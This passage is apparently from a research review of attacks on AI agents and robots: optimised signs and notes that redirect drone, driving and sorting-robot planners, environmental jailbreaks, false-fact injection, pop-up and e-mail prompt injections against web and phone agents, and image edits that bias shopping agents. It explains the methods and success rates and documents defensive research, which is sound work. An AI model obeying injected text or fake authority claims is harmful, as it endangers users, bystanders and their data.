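The last column shows that, in the driving task, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's output on a third of the new pictures even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new pictures to its better reading, though two models are too few to establish this. If they are right, progress in reading would make robots easier to attack unless developers also taught models which text to ignore.

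On GPT-4o, the signs worked as well on new pictures as on the ones used in the search. Burbano and colleagues call this transferability, but it does not show that a sign made for one model works on another, because each search queried the model it was meant to attack. Searching over many views was important to the signs' success on new pictures. When the researchers optimised a separate sign for each landing picture, success on GPT-4o rose to 84% on those pictures but fell to 48% on new ones.

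SceneTAP did much worse than CHAI on the pictures used in the search. On GPT-4o it succeeded in 6% of cases in the landing task, 56% in the driving task and 77% in the tracking task, although it had the advantage of planning for each picture individually. SceneTAP makes its plan without learning whether the attack works, whereas CHAI can try again, so much of the gap may reflect the value of trial and error. SceneTAP also tries to keep the text inconspicuous, while CHAI may choose glaring colours.

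Burbano and colleagues also tested the effects of wording and colour separately. In the landing task on GPT-4o, poorly chosen text in optimised colours succeeded in 6% of cases, CHAI's phrases in plain colours in 26%, and the full method in 73%. In the tracking task, the figures were 0%, 87% and 92%. Wording therefore matters more than colour, and the benefit of optimised colours varies widely. The plain-colour test used every phrase on CHAI's list, whereas the full method could pick the best one, so some of the apparent benefit of colour may come from the choice of phrase. UC Santa Cruz reports that the researchers do not yet know why appearance matters.

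### From inserted signs to printed ones

Burbano and colleagues ran a physical test with a small robotic car in a university building. Another small car blocked its way, so the correct decision was to stop. They optimised a sign on photographs of such scenes, printed it and fixed it either to the other car or beside the route. They then took new pictures with the robot's camera, varying the lighting and the positions of the car and the sign. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the other car and 93% with it beside the route, compared with 4% with no sign. For InternVL2.5 the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%.

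GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it detected the danger. In one case it described the vehicle ahead, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then chose to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

A drone's view changes as it flies, so a sign that works in one image might stop working a moment later. Burbano and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator with one clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. A sign on the debris-covered roof diverted the drone in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle changed throughout the approach.

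Poor weather gave little protection either, as the landing and tracking signs still succeeded in 63% to 80% of cases with artificial rain added to the pictures. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed DriveLM's decision in individual examples. An attacker could therefore choose a language that works on the model but that most bystanders can't read.

All these experiments compare an optimised sign with no sign, and in principle any unexpected board might confuse a model. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because poorly chosen words failed in the landing and tracking tasks on GPT-4o, and the harmless greeting failed in the August 2026 sorting-robot study by Samarakoon and colleagues.

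### Which notes the sorting robot obeyed

CHAI searches for wording that works but does not show why it works. To study that question, Samarakoon and colleagues used 20 fixed notes in four groups of five. One group contained plain labels, such as one that marked a collection point. Notes in another group stated a new sorting rule. The other two groups contained notes that were presented as coming from the system, the operator or a safety procedure, and notes that contradicted the command.

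The researchers combined these notes and the greeting with three table layouts and three versions of the operator's command. One command asked for any fruit to go in the blue basket, another specified a banana, and the third stated the whole sorting rule and told the robot to begin with a fruit. They ran each combination ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. The overall success rates were 27.0% on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini and 5.0% on Qwen, but these are averages over groups that differed greatly.

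| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claim of authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |

*Attack success rates in the experiments of Samarakoon and colleagues, averaged over the three commands.*

Placement and relevance may explain why plain labels failed in the sorting task, while a false label on a car was very effective in the tracking task. Every note on the sorting table lay in the same place below the row of baskets, so a label did not clearly mark the wrong basket. The lettering in the tracking task was on the car itself and directly answered the question CloudTrack had to answer about it. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that text works best when it is relevant to the question. A label stuck to the red basket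 might have worked better.

Notes that claim authority state who is speaking, which the context does not otherwise establish. The model cannot verify the claim and can evaluate it only by its wording. The five notes in this group varied in effectiveness, and some that succeeded on GPT-4o and Gemini almost never succeeded on Qwen.

More detailed commands did not make the robot safer. On GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded in 19% of trials when the command named only the basket, 30% when it also named the banana and 32% when it gave the full sorting rule. On Gemini, the figures were 21%, 26% and 41%. Notes that stated a new rule succeeded only when the command gave the full sorting rule, in 20% of trials on GPT-4o, 38% on Gemini and 6% on Qwen.

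Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that stating the rule gave the notes something to overwrite. Whether the command named the destination may also have mattered. The first two commands name the blue basket, while the third leaves the model to work out the destination from the rule, and a destination the model has to work out may be easier to override than one it is given. A command that gave both the rule and the destination would help to distinguish these explanations.

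Such results are less precise than the number of trials suggests. The 38% on Gemini comes from 150 trials, but these are ten repetitions of only 15 situations (five notes in three layouts). The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so the repetitions were probably very similar. Notes with other wording could produce quite different rates.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. Samarakoon and colleagues infer that the models read the text and knowingly deferred to it. The result makes it unlikely that the models mistook one basket for another, and it fits GPT-4o's explanation in the robotic-car test. But the answer format asked for the item, the basket and the movements before the reason, so the models wrote their explanations after giving the basket. The explanations may be justifications that had no influence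 on the choice.

When an attack failed, the models usually did not mention the note. Gemini explicitly rejected it in 30% of these cases, Qwen in 20% and GPT-4o in 11%. Samarakoon and colleagues suspect that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid less attention to text in the scene, and that more conspicuous notes might work on it.

All these rates come from still photographs and from models of 2024 and 2025, so they may not hold for current robots.

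### Harmful instructions on a wall

In the experiments so far, the robot already had a legitimate task and the attacker tried to change its outcome. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, asked whether text on a wall could make a household robot do something harmful when nobody had given it a task. They call this an indirect environmental jailbreak. They tested it in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, using software to add the text to the robot's camera images. The 3,957 harmful instructions included orders to damage objects, hurt people or animals, and invade privacy.

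With Qwen3-VL as the planner, unmodified harmful requests succeeded in 29% of cases when given to the model directly and in 57% when placed in the scene. Developers may have focused safety training on requests from users, which would leave models less likely to refuse requests that appear in images. Li and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite the requests, for instance as emergency notices, and tested the drafts on a related Qwen model. This raised success to 75%. The rewritten requests succeeded in 59% of cases on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.0, 32% on DeepSeek-VL2, 30% on GLM-4.5 and 21% on Claude 3.5. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded, so these rates include its errors.

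The attack succeeded in 74% to 75% of cases, whether the text was on the floor, a table, a wall or the camera itself. But a text-recognition program could read about nine in ten of the inserted texts, so the experiment did not cover writing that was distant or partly hidden.

An attacker can also use text to stop a robot from working. Li and colleagues added text intended to make harmless tasks look unsafe. The share of ordinary household tasks for which GPT-4o produced a successful plan fell from 53% to 13%, and the share for Qwen3-VL fell from 60% to 14%. A safety rule that makes the robot refuse whenever it finds suspicious text could make such attacks easier.

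### Robots that share a planner

Nagaraja and colleagues extended their kitchen experiment to teams of robots controlled by one planner. A single call to GPT-4o-mini contained all the robots' observations in a fixed order and returned an action for each robot. The researchers inserted the attacker's text directly into one robot's list of observations rather than using a sign and a camera, so the experiment assumed that the robot had read the text perfectly.

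When Nagaraja and colleagues altered the observations of the first of two robots, the second robot performed at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs, although its own observations were unaltered. Altering the second robot's observations never had this effect on the first. In a team of three, text given to the first robot affected each of the others in three of five runs, while text given to the last affected neither of the others. The researchers attribute this to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model has already chosen the first robot's action when it reads the second robot's text. But a language model processes the whole prompt before it generates any action, so this cannot be the full explanation. The model may simply tend to assign additional work to robots later in the list.

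The team completed both its own task and the attacker's in 13 of 30 attacked runs. In those runs, a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong. The fault would also be hard to trace, because the robot that broke the egg was often not the one that had received the text.

Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the spread of the attack. In a repeat of the two-robot test, the second robot followed the attacker's text in three of five runs when the robots shared a call and in none when they had separate calls. The robots still shared a memory. A text that presented the egg as a threat to the food the second robot was carrying reached that robot through the shared memory and led it to break the egg in one of five runs.

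### False facts and the step from plan to movement

Many planners receive no image. Instead, other software turns camera data into a written description of the objects, their positions and the progress of the task, and the language model plans from that description. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed entries in such descriptions. The changes introduce false facts rather than instructions, for example that an object is somewhere else or that a step has a different requirement. This attack requires more access than placing a printed sign, because the false entry has to get into the robot's own records. The researchers insert it directly and do not explain how an outsider would do so.

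The planners were newer than those in the other studies. False facts produced the attacker's plan in 99% of cases on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 97% on Qwen-3.6-Plus and 79% on GPT-5.6-luna. These figures are averages over three simulated environments and count only tasks that the agent completed when not under attack. In AI2-THOR, one of the three environments, false facts succeeded in 100% of cases on Qwen-3.6-Plus and 48% on GPT-5.6-luna, while the same goals phrased as commands succeeded in only 6% and 7%. In some settings, therefore, these newer models disregarded inserted commands but still acted on false descriptions. Commands succeeded more often in the other two environments, where they changed the plan in 29% to 81% of cases.

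False facts worked much more often when they looked like ordinary records. In an AI2-THOR test, the attack succeeded at the planning stage 100% of the time when the researchers matched the false information to a suitable type of entry and required the altered entries to agree with one another. Its success rate fell to 12.5% without the matching and to 37.5% without the requirement that entries agree.

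Liu, Wang and colleagues also had a physical humanoid robot walk a fixed route. After they altered the description of its surroundings, it left the route and went towards a computer. The planner received no camera images, so they typed in both the true and the false description by hand. The demonstration therefore did not include an attack on the robot's vision.

In the simulators, the robot achieved the attacker's goal in only 46% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, although the planners produced plans for it far more often. Some plans included actions the robot could not perform or objects it could not reach. Success rates that count only plans, such as those for the sorting robot, may therefore overstate how often an attack would succeed on a working machine. The drop from plan to execution would probably be smaller for the sorting robot, because putting a banana in the red basket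 is no harder than putting it in the blue one.

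## Readable instructions on screens and in documents

A software agent can act on a plan more directly than a robot can, because it doesn't have to move a physical arm. After each click, the agent receives the new state of the screen and chooses its next action. A task can take dozens of such steps, and any of the screens may contain text that a stranger wrote.

### How hostile text reaches the agent

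An agent's design determines what the model receives at each step. Some agents give the model only a screenshot. Others give it the page's HTML or its accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, links and text that browsers produce for screen-reading software. Many combine a screenshot with this list and label every clickable element with a number, which the model uses to select it.

These differences affect which text can influence the agent. A comment in the page's code reaches an agent that reads HTML but never appears in a screenshot. Words inside a picture appear in the screenshot but usually not in the code. A visible pop-up or e-mail normally reaches both kinds of agent.

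An attacker can place such text without breaking into anything. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) point out in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that attackers can buy advertising space on a website or email a clickable picture. Strangers can also write reviews on shopping sites, profiles on job sites and calendar invitations. An agent that processes invoices or forms receives pictures of documents from outside.

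The text then has to compete with the user's request. The household robots that obeyed harmful text on a wall had no other task, but a software agent almost always has one. If the user asks for the total on an invoice, the model can treat a stray instruction on the invoice as part of the document. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that current models read text in pictures well but may treat it as data, perhaps because developers train them to follow instructions mainly in typed text. An attacker therefore has to make the hostile text look like a step in the user's task or find another way to avoid conflict with the user's request.

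### Pop-ups that look like part of the task

Zhang, Yu and Yang took the first approach, inserting pop-ups into 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a test environment with ordinary desktop programs, and 72 from VisualWebArena, the test websites on which Wu and colleagues tried altered photographs. Each pop-up had a few words to attract the agent's attention, an instruction to click and a fake button. The researchers also put similar text in the accessibility tree for agents that read it. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up on 86% of the screens that contained one. They clicked blank pop-ups less than 4% of the time, so the words, not the unexpected box, caused the clicks.

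The 86% figure assumes that the attacker knows the user's request, because the words at the top of the pop-up summarised it. An advertiser would not know the request. When a language model guessed it from the screen instead, success fell from 93% to 54% on desktop agents that used only screenshots, from 92% to 34% on desktop agents that also read the accessibility tree, and from 62% to 8% on web agents. A fake virus warning, which needs no knowledge of the request, succeeded in 90%, 58% and 1% of cases on the same three types of agent.

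A rate per screen can also understate the danger, since a single click may be enough to install malware. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the agent clicked the pop-up on only 10% of the screens that had one, but did so at least once in 44% of the tasks. The attack often failed when the next step was obvious, such as when the page already showed the information the user wanted or the user had told the agent to use a command-line terminal.

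The agents wrote reasoning before each action. In about nine in ten of the successful attacks that the researchers examined, this reasoning mentioned the click location given in the pop-up. In a few cases, however, the agent described the correct next step and then clicked the location given in the pop-up. A monitor that checks only the reasoning would miss such attacks.

### From a click to a harmful task

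In the pop-up experiments, the researchers discarded the agent's click on a pop-up, so nothing happened after it. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would go on to complete a harmful task, such as finding a file with bank details and sending it to the attacker. In its 306 test cases, the hostile text appeared in pop-ups on copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, or in messages or e-mails on copies of Messenger and an e-mail service. Three language models decided by majority vote whether the agent had completed the harmful task in each run, and their verdicts matched human judgement in 95% of the cases checked.

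Cao, Lim and colleagues tested browser agents and computer-use agents, which can open files and run commands. The computer-use agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They completed the harmful task in up to 51% of cases on a single platform, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so on the news site. The browser agents completed it in up to 100% of cases on a single platform. They ran on GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.

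Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that 100% as a browser agent on the copy of Amazon, but only 32% there as a computer-use agent. Cao, Lim and colleagues attribute the lower figure to protections that Anthropic, Claude's developer, built into the model and the computer-use software. The gap is an unreliable measure of how much those protections help, because the browser agents ran the same model, the two kinds of agent received different test cases, and the browser agents could also read the hostile text in the page's code.

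The user's request made a large difference on the e-mail service. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task in 97% of cases when asked to reply to e-mails, but in only 17% when asked to summarise them. This may be because an instruction to send something fits with a task that already involves writing messages. That cannot be the only factor, because the user also asked for a summary on the news site, and every browser agent still attempted the harmful task in at least about 95% of cases.

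On a phone, hostile text can also arrive in the middle of a task. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GhostEI-Bench*, ran agents on an emulated Android phone with 14 apps. In 75 of their 110 test cases, a deceptive window or text message appeared while the agent was working. In another 24 cases the user's own request was harmful, and in the remaining 11 the phone already contained sensitive information that the agent might mishandle. The researchers reported a vulnerability rate,

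$$V = \frac{\text{full successes} + \text{partial successes}}{\text{all cases} - \text{ordinary failures}},$$

where an ordinary failure is a run in which the agent failed at its task without falling for the attack. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 16%. The rates for the other models were between 40% and 56%. These included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and UI-TARS, a model that its developers trained specifically to operate screens.

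GPT-4o fell fully or partly for the attack in 45 of the 110 cases (41%), or 55% of the 82 cases that remain after excluding its ordinary failures. Nearly a third of the cases involved no injected instruction, so the rate also measures other weaknesses. Chen, Song and colleagues did find, though, that the windows and messages succeeded more often than the other two kinds of attack. Letting a model reason longer before acting did not lower the rate, which stayed at 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and rose from 55% to 60% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

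### What makes an agent click

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varies the parts of an attack separately. Its 35 hostile texts each combine one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five known ways to manipulate language models. The benchmark pairs these texts with 18 ordinary tasks on copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork, for 630 combinations. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a link or button that leads to the attacker's site. The agents read the pages through the accessibility tree, so the results concern text and not images.

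The attacks succeeded in 25% of runs on average. The rate was 13% on GPT-5, 17% on Llama 4 Maverick, 20% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 27% on GPT-OSS-120B, 30% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43% on DeepSeek-R1. Llama's low rate may partly reflect a lack of skill, because the model completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when not under attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 looks fairly resistant in this test and on the emulated phone, but it completed the harmful task in 84% to 97% of cases on VPI-Bench's shopping, travel and news sites. The tests differ in their attacks, their definitions of success and the software around the model, so a low attack success rate in one is weak evidence that another agent built on the same model is safe.

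The choice of persuasion principle made only a modest difference. Each of the seven accounted for 10% to 18% of the successes, compared with about 14% if all had worked equally well. The form of the attack mattered much more. Korgul and colleagues compared buttons with links on one e-mail task, using three models and otherwise matching texts. The buttons succeeded in 46% to 66% of cases and the links in 6% to 9%.

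Small references to the user's task also made the attacks more successful. The researchers changed at most a fifth of the wording, for example to mention the details of a meeting instead of unspecified content. Average success across the six models rose from 3% to 19% on a calendar task and from 7% to 17% on a food-delivery task. The researchers tested this on only two tasks, which they chose for their vulnerability, but the result agrees with the pop-up experiments. It also suggests that an attacker does not need to know the exact request, since people often give agents similar jobs. An attacker who puts text in a calendar entry, for example, can assume that the agent is looking up a meeting.

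### Dictating the start of the reply

Asking for a harmful action works less well on some newer models. Chen, Tsai and colleagues wrote instructions in the style of VPI-Bench into pictures of documents to try to make models from 2026 call a particular tool. They succeeded in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perturbations computed on other models did even worse.

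The test was stricter than most earlier ones. It used 100 document images, each with an ordinary question from the user, and the attacker could alter only the image. In the tool-call test, the model had a tool that it was supposed to use only if the user's request required it. The attack succeeded only if the model called the tool with the exact function name and arguments the attacker had chosen. In the private-data test, the model's standing instructions contained invented personal details and told it not to disclose them. The attack succeeded if the answer contained the particular detail the attacker wanted.

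In the researchers' Repeat-After-Me method, the attacker writes in the image how the model's reply should begin, rather than trying to persuade the model to adopt a new task. The model can comply and still answer the user's question afterwards, so the attacker's instruction conflicts less with the user's.

The method takes advantage of how language models write. They generate an answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If $x$ is everything the model has received, $a$ the opening of its answer and $c$ the continuation, then

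$$p(a, c \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\; p(c \mid a, x).$$

The attacker writes the text to raise the first factor. In the tool-call test, $a$ is the complete call, so the attack succeeds once the model reproduces it. In the private-data test, the attacker does not know the private detail, so they dictate the start of a sentence that the detail would naturally complete. Once the model has written this opening, the second factor is often high, so the model tends to finish the sentence with the detail.

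As in CHAI's search for effective signs, an attacking language model improves the wording by trial and error. It proposes several versions at a time, a judge model scores how close each of the target's replies came to the goal, and the attacking model rewrites the best version. The search ends at the first success or after 1,600 queries. The researchers also kept a library of wordings that had worked, which gave later searches a better starting point. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as both attacker and judge, but determined the final success rates with a fixed rule rather than the judge's scores.

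| Model | Tool call: goal described | Tool call: reply dictated | Tool call: with library | Tool call: full method | Private data: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
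| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% | 82% |

*Attack success rates in the experiments of Chen, Tsai and colleagues. The full method adds refinement by the attacking model.*

Dictating the reply raised the average tool-call rate from 9% to 32% without any search, with the gain coming from Gemini and the three open models. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, neither the dictated reply nor the library brought the rate above 6%, so almost all of the 47% came from refinement. The 47% is the share of documents for which the search found a working text within 1,600 queries, and someone who sent a single untested image would do much worse. Half of the successful searches on Gemini ended in the first round, while the median on Claude was 17 rounds.

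The attacker in these experiments could query the target model and knew the user's question. To test whether the attacks depended on knowing the question, the researchers put successful texts into other documents with other questions. The texts still produced the tool call in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini, and some also worked on another company's model. Making the lettering very faint to hide it from people reduced the tool-call rate to zero on the more resistant models, Claude and GPT-5.5, but hardly changed it on Gemini.

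In all of these tests, the image was part of the user's message. Many agents instead receive screenshots and files as tool output, which developers train models to trust less than user messages. Chen, Tsai and colleagues did not test the attack through tool output, but they expect it to be less effective there. In a separate test on a real installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, they used an image together with a text message to make the agent run a malicious program.

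### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Security researchers have redirected several commercial agents. Korgul and colleagues list three cases from 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser followed instructions hidden in Reddit posts. Invisible text in an e-mail manipulated Google's Gemini in Gmail. Text on GitHub led OpenAI's Operator agent to a page that extracted the user's private data. The cases came from security audits, a bounty programme and an independent researcher. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets. These cases show that products in use can be vulnerable, but not how often anyone attacks them.

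In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages from October 2025 for phrases typical of injected instructions, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. After checking the matches, they counted 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. Some instructions had several aims. More than half were meant to make a model produce nonsense or otherwise disrupt it, about 4,100 to protect personal or copyrighted material from automated collection, and 3,100 to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Much of this activity therefore seems to come from site owners who want to keep AI systems away rather than from people trying to steal information.

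About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and the researchers found only 236 that a visitor could see. An agent that works only from screenshots would not receive the hidden ones. To measure the instructions' effect, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained 100 of them. The models complied in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% when small models received only a page's plain text, without the code showing that the instruction was hidden. Agents that can act might behave differently.

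Malicious instructions appear to be increasing. Google searched public web pages and found that many apparent attacks were only articles about prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the number Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. However, Google saw few advanced attacks, and Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes its conclusion that attackers had not yet used recent research at scale. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint described ten examples from live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that one of them contained complete instructions for a $5,000 payment.

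The best-documented attempt at theft became public in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden instructions to pay in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one that offered programmers a software library and included instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee. Zscaler tried the site on a test agent with 26 models, and the agent paid with four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's account had received some payments, but none matched the fee listed on the site, so it is unclear whether any real user's agent paid. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools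 for such attacks.

There is much less evidence about images. Khodayari and colleagues, like Google, searched the text and code of pages, so neither search would have found an instruction inside a picture. Both searches could also have missed sites that show hostile text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

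## Images edited to win an agent's choice

An image can also steer an agent without containing any words. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to pick a good backpack, and the agent compares the photographs in four listings. One seller can replace their own photograph but cannot change the others or the user's request. A semantic image edit alters what that photograph depicts or suggests so that the agent prefers it. The agent still does what the user asked, so a filter for hostile instructions would not detect the edit.

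Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025) describe TRAP (Targeted Redirecting of Agentic Preferences), an automatic way to make such edits. The method is unrelated to the web-agent benchmark by Korgul and colleagues that shares the acronym.

### How TRAP rebuilds a picture

In a TRAP attack, the attacker uses CLIP to embed the seller's photograph and a favourable description. *TRAP*, a summary of the paper on the website Papernotes, gives "luxury" and "premium quality" as examples. The attacker then moves the photograph's embedding towards the description's and generates a new picture from the altered embedding.

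If the embedding moved all the way, the result would look luxurious but might no longer be the same backpack. The search therefore balances three aims. If $x$ is the original picture, $e$ its embedding, $t$ the embedding of the description, $e'$ the altered embedding and $x'$ the picture generated from it, TRAP minimises

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{look}}(x', x) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{sem}}(e', t) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{dist}}(e', e).$$

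The first term measures how different the two pictures look, using LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from each. The second term is the distance between the altered embedding and the favourable description, so reducing it adds the meaning the attacker wants. The third term protects the item's identity. A small extra network splits an embedding into common features and features that distinguish the picture, and the term penalises changes to the latter. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the balance between the three terms.

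Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, then produces the new picture. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a written description. TRAP starts from a noisy copy of an existing picture and guides the process with the altered embedding. The more noise it adds, the less of the original remains. TRAP tries noise settings from 0.3 to 0.8, where 0 leaves the picture unchanged and 1 replaces it completely.

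TRAP also computes a mask that is meant to confine the edit to the item in the foreground. In the first version of the paper, however, the method averages this mask to a single number and multiplies the common features by it. Averaging removes the information about where to make changes, so the mask probably does little to confine the edit.

Finally, the attacker shows the agent the new picture alongside its competitors and counts how often the agent picks it. The attacker runs the process for up to 20 rounds, adjusting the embedding 20 times in each, and keeps the version the agent picks most often. The process stops early once the agent picks the picture more often than chance. The attacker needs to see the agent's choices but not its weights.

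### What a success rate of 100% means

Kang and colleagues started with 100 captioned photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. For each one, they generated a picture from an unflattering description and checked that the agent rarely chose it. They then placed the picture in a row with three competing pictures and had the agent choose 100 times, shuffling the order each time so that a preference for one position could not decide the result.

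| Picture | LLaVA-1.5-34B | Gemma3-8B | Mistral-small-3.1-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattractive starting picture | 21% | 17% | 14% |
| Regenerated without optimisation | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| Perturbed with SPSA | 36% | 27% | 22% |
| Perturbed with Bandit | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Edited with TRAP | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Attack success rates in the first experiments of Kang and colleagues. SPSA and Bandit are older methods that estimate useful pixel changes from a model's answers.*

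The second row, a control, shows that passing a picture through the image generator did not by itself make an agent more likely to choose it.

The 100% does not mean that the agent always chose the edited picture. An attack counted as successful if the agent picked the picture in more than a quarter of the trials, so 26 picks out of 100 were enough, even though the agent had preferred a competitor 74 times. A picture exactly as appealing as its three competitors would pass this test by luck almost half the time:

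$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(100, \tfrac14) \ge 26\big) \approx 0.45.$$

Kang and colleagues also plotted the success rate against stricter thresholds, and it stayed high, so most edited pictures must have won clearly more than a quarter of the choices. This is stronger evidence than the headline figure, particularly since the search stops once a picture wins one choice in four. The average share of choices before and after the edit would have shown the size of the effect more directly.

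Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile with the definition of success. The researchers selected starting pictures that fell below the success threshold, so the success rate for those pictures should be close to zero, but the reported rates are 14% to 21%. These figures may instead be the average share of choices the pictures received. The researchers also reported increases of up to four percentage points on LLaVA after rewording the agent's prompt, which is impossible from a baseline of 100%.

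The starting pictures also made the attack easier. Part of the improvement may have only repaired the damage done by the unflattering description, and a seller who already has a good photograph has less to gain. The attacker also needs many observations. At 100 trials per round, 20 rounds would require 2,000 choices for a single picture, not counting any search over the generator's settings. A seller could collect these from a model they run themselves, but an online shop is unlikely to reveal how often visiting agents chose a photograph over its competitors.

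In the first version of the paper, the only defence was to add random noise to the picture, and TRAP still succeeded every time. This was to be expected, because noise can disrupt a finely computed pixel pattern but doesn't make an attractive backpack look less appealing.

The published version, presented at NeurIPS, covers six models and adds two stronger competing attacks. Papernotes reports that TRAP succeeded in 63% of cases on GPT-4o, 94% on CogVLM and 99% on a newer Mistral model. The better of the two added attacks reached 85% on LLaVA but only 12% on GPT-4o. Papernotes also reports that TRAP's success rate never fell below 74% in tests with two methods for detecting manipulated images. On shopping web pages, TRAP succeeded in 51% of cases. Such pages are closer to what a real agent sees than a row of bare pictures, so the 51% is probably a better guide to the practical risk than the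 100%.

Papernotes also reports that, without the term that pulls the embedding towards the favourable description, TRAP still succeeded in 70% to 90% of cases on four models. If this is correct, much of the attack's strength may come from generating many versions and testing them on the agent, as with CHAI's search for effective signs.

The first version of *TRAP* described its edits as imperceptible to humans, but the published abstract calls them visually subtle. "Imperceptible" suits a perturbation that changes each pixel by a few brightness steps, whereas TRAP redraws the picture, and its loss discourages visible differences without limiting them. Someone who compared the original and edited images might easily see what had changed. But a shopper normally sees only the edited one, so it just has to look natural.

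### Ordinary improvements that sway agents

A seller may be able to use a simpler method than TRAP. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) asked an image editor to make pictures more appealing without changing the item shown. They used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, booking a hotel and selecting a job candidate. Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose between pairs of versions. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to detect choices that depended on position.

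This single instruction raised the probability that a model chose a picture by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Cherep and colleagues then searched for better edits. In their own search method, three runs of Gemini 3 Flash judge two versions of a picture. A language model uses the judges' reasons to write new editing instructions for the losing version, and the best resulting picture replaces it. The search ends when the votes are nearly even, which takes about 17 rounds on average. This method and one of the two others they tested often added another 10 to 30 points.

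Only Gemini 3 Flash judged the pictures during the search, but the edited pictures also influenced models from other companies. A seller could therefore optimise a photograph on one model and use it on agents whose choices they never observe. This removes TRAP's most demanding requirement, although Cherep and colleagues allowed larger and more obvious changes.

The winning edits resembled common advertising techniques. Hotels gained plants, warm lighting and more luxurious furniture. Houses appeared at twilight with lusher gardens and less clutter, job candidates wore business clothes, and products appeared in everyday settings with people using them. When the researchers wrote these themes into one editing instruction, the resulting pictures of hotels and houses did nearly as well as the optimised ones, and the pictures of candidates did slightly better than the optimised ones. For products,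 the themes worked less well than a plain request for a more appealing picture, perhaps because different products need different edits.

People had much the same preferences as the models, at least for edits of this kind. In online experiments with 154 participants, they chose the original pictures in about 30% of comparisons, the simple edits in 56% to 62% and the optimised ones in 62% to 68%.

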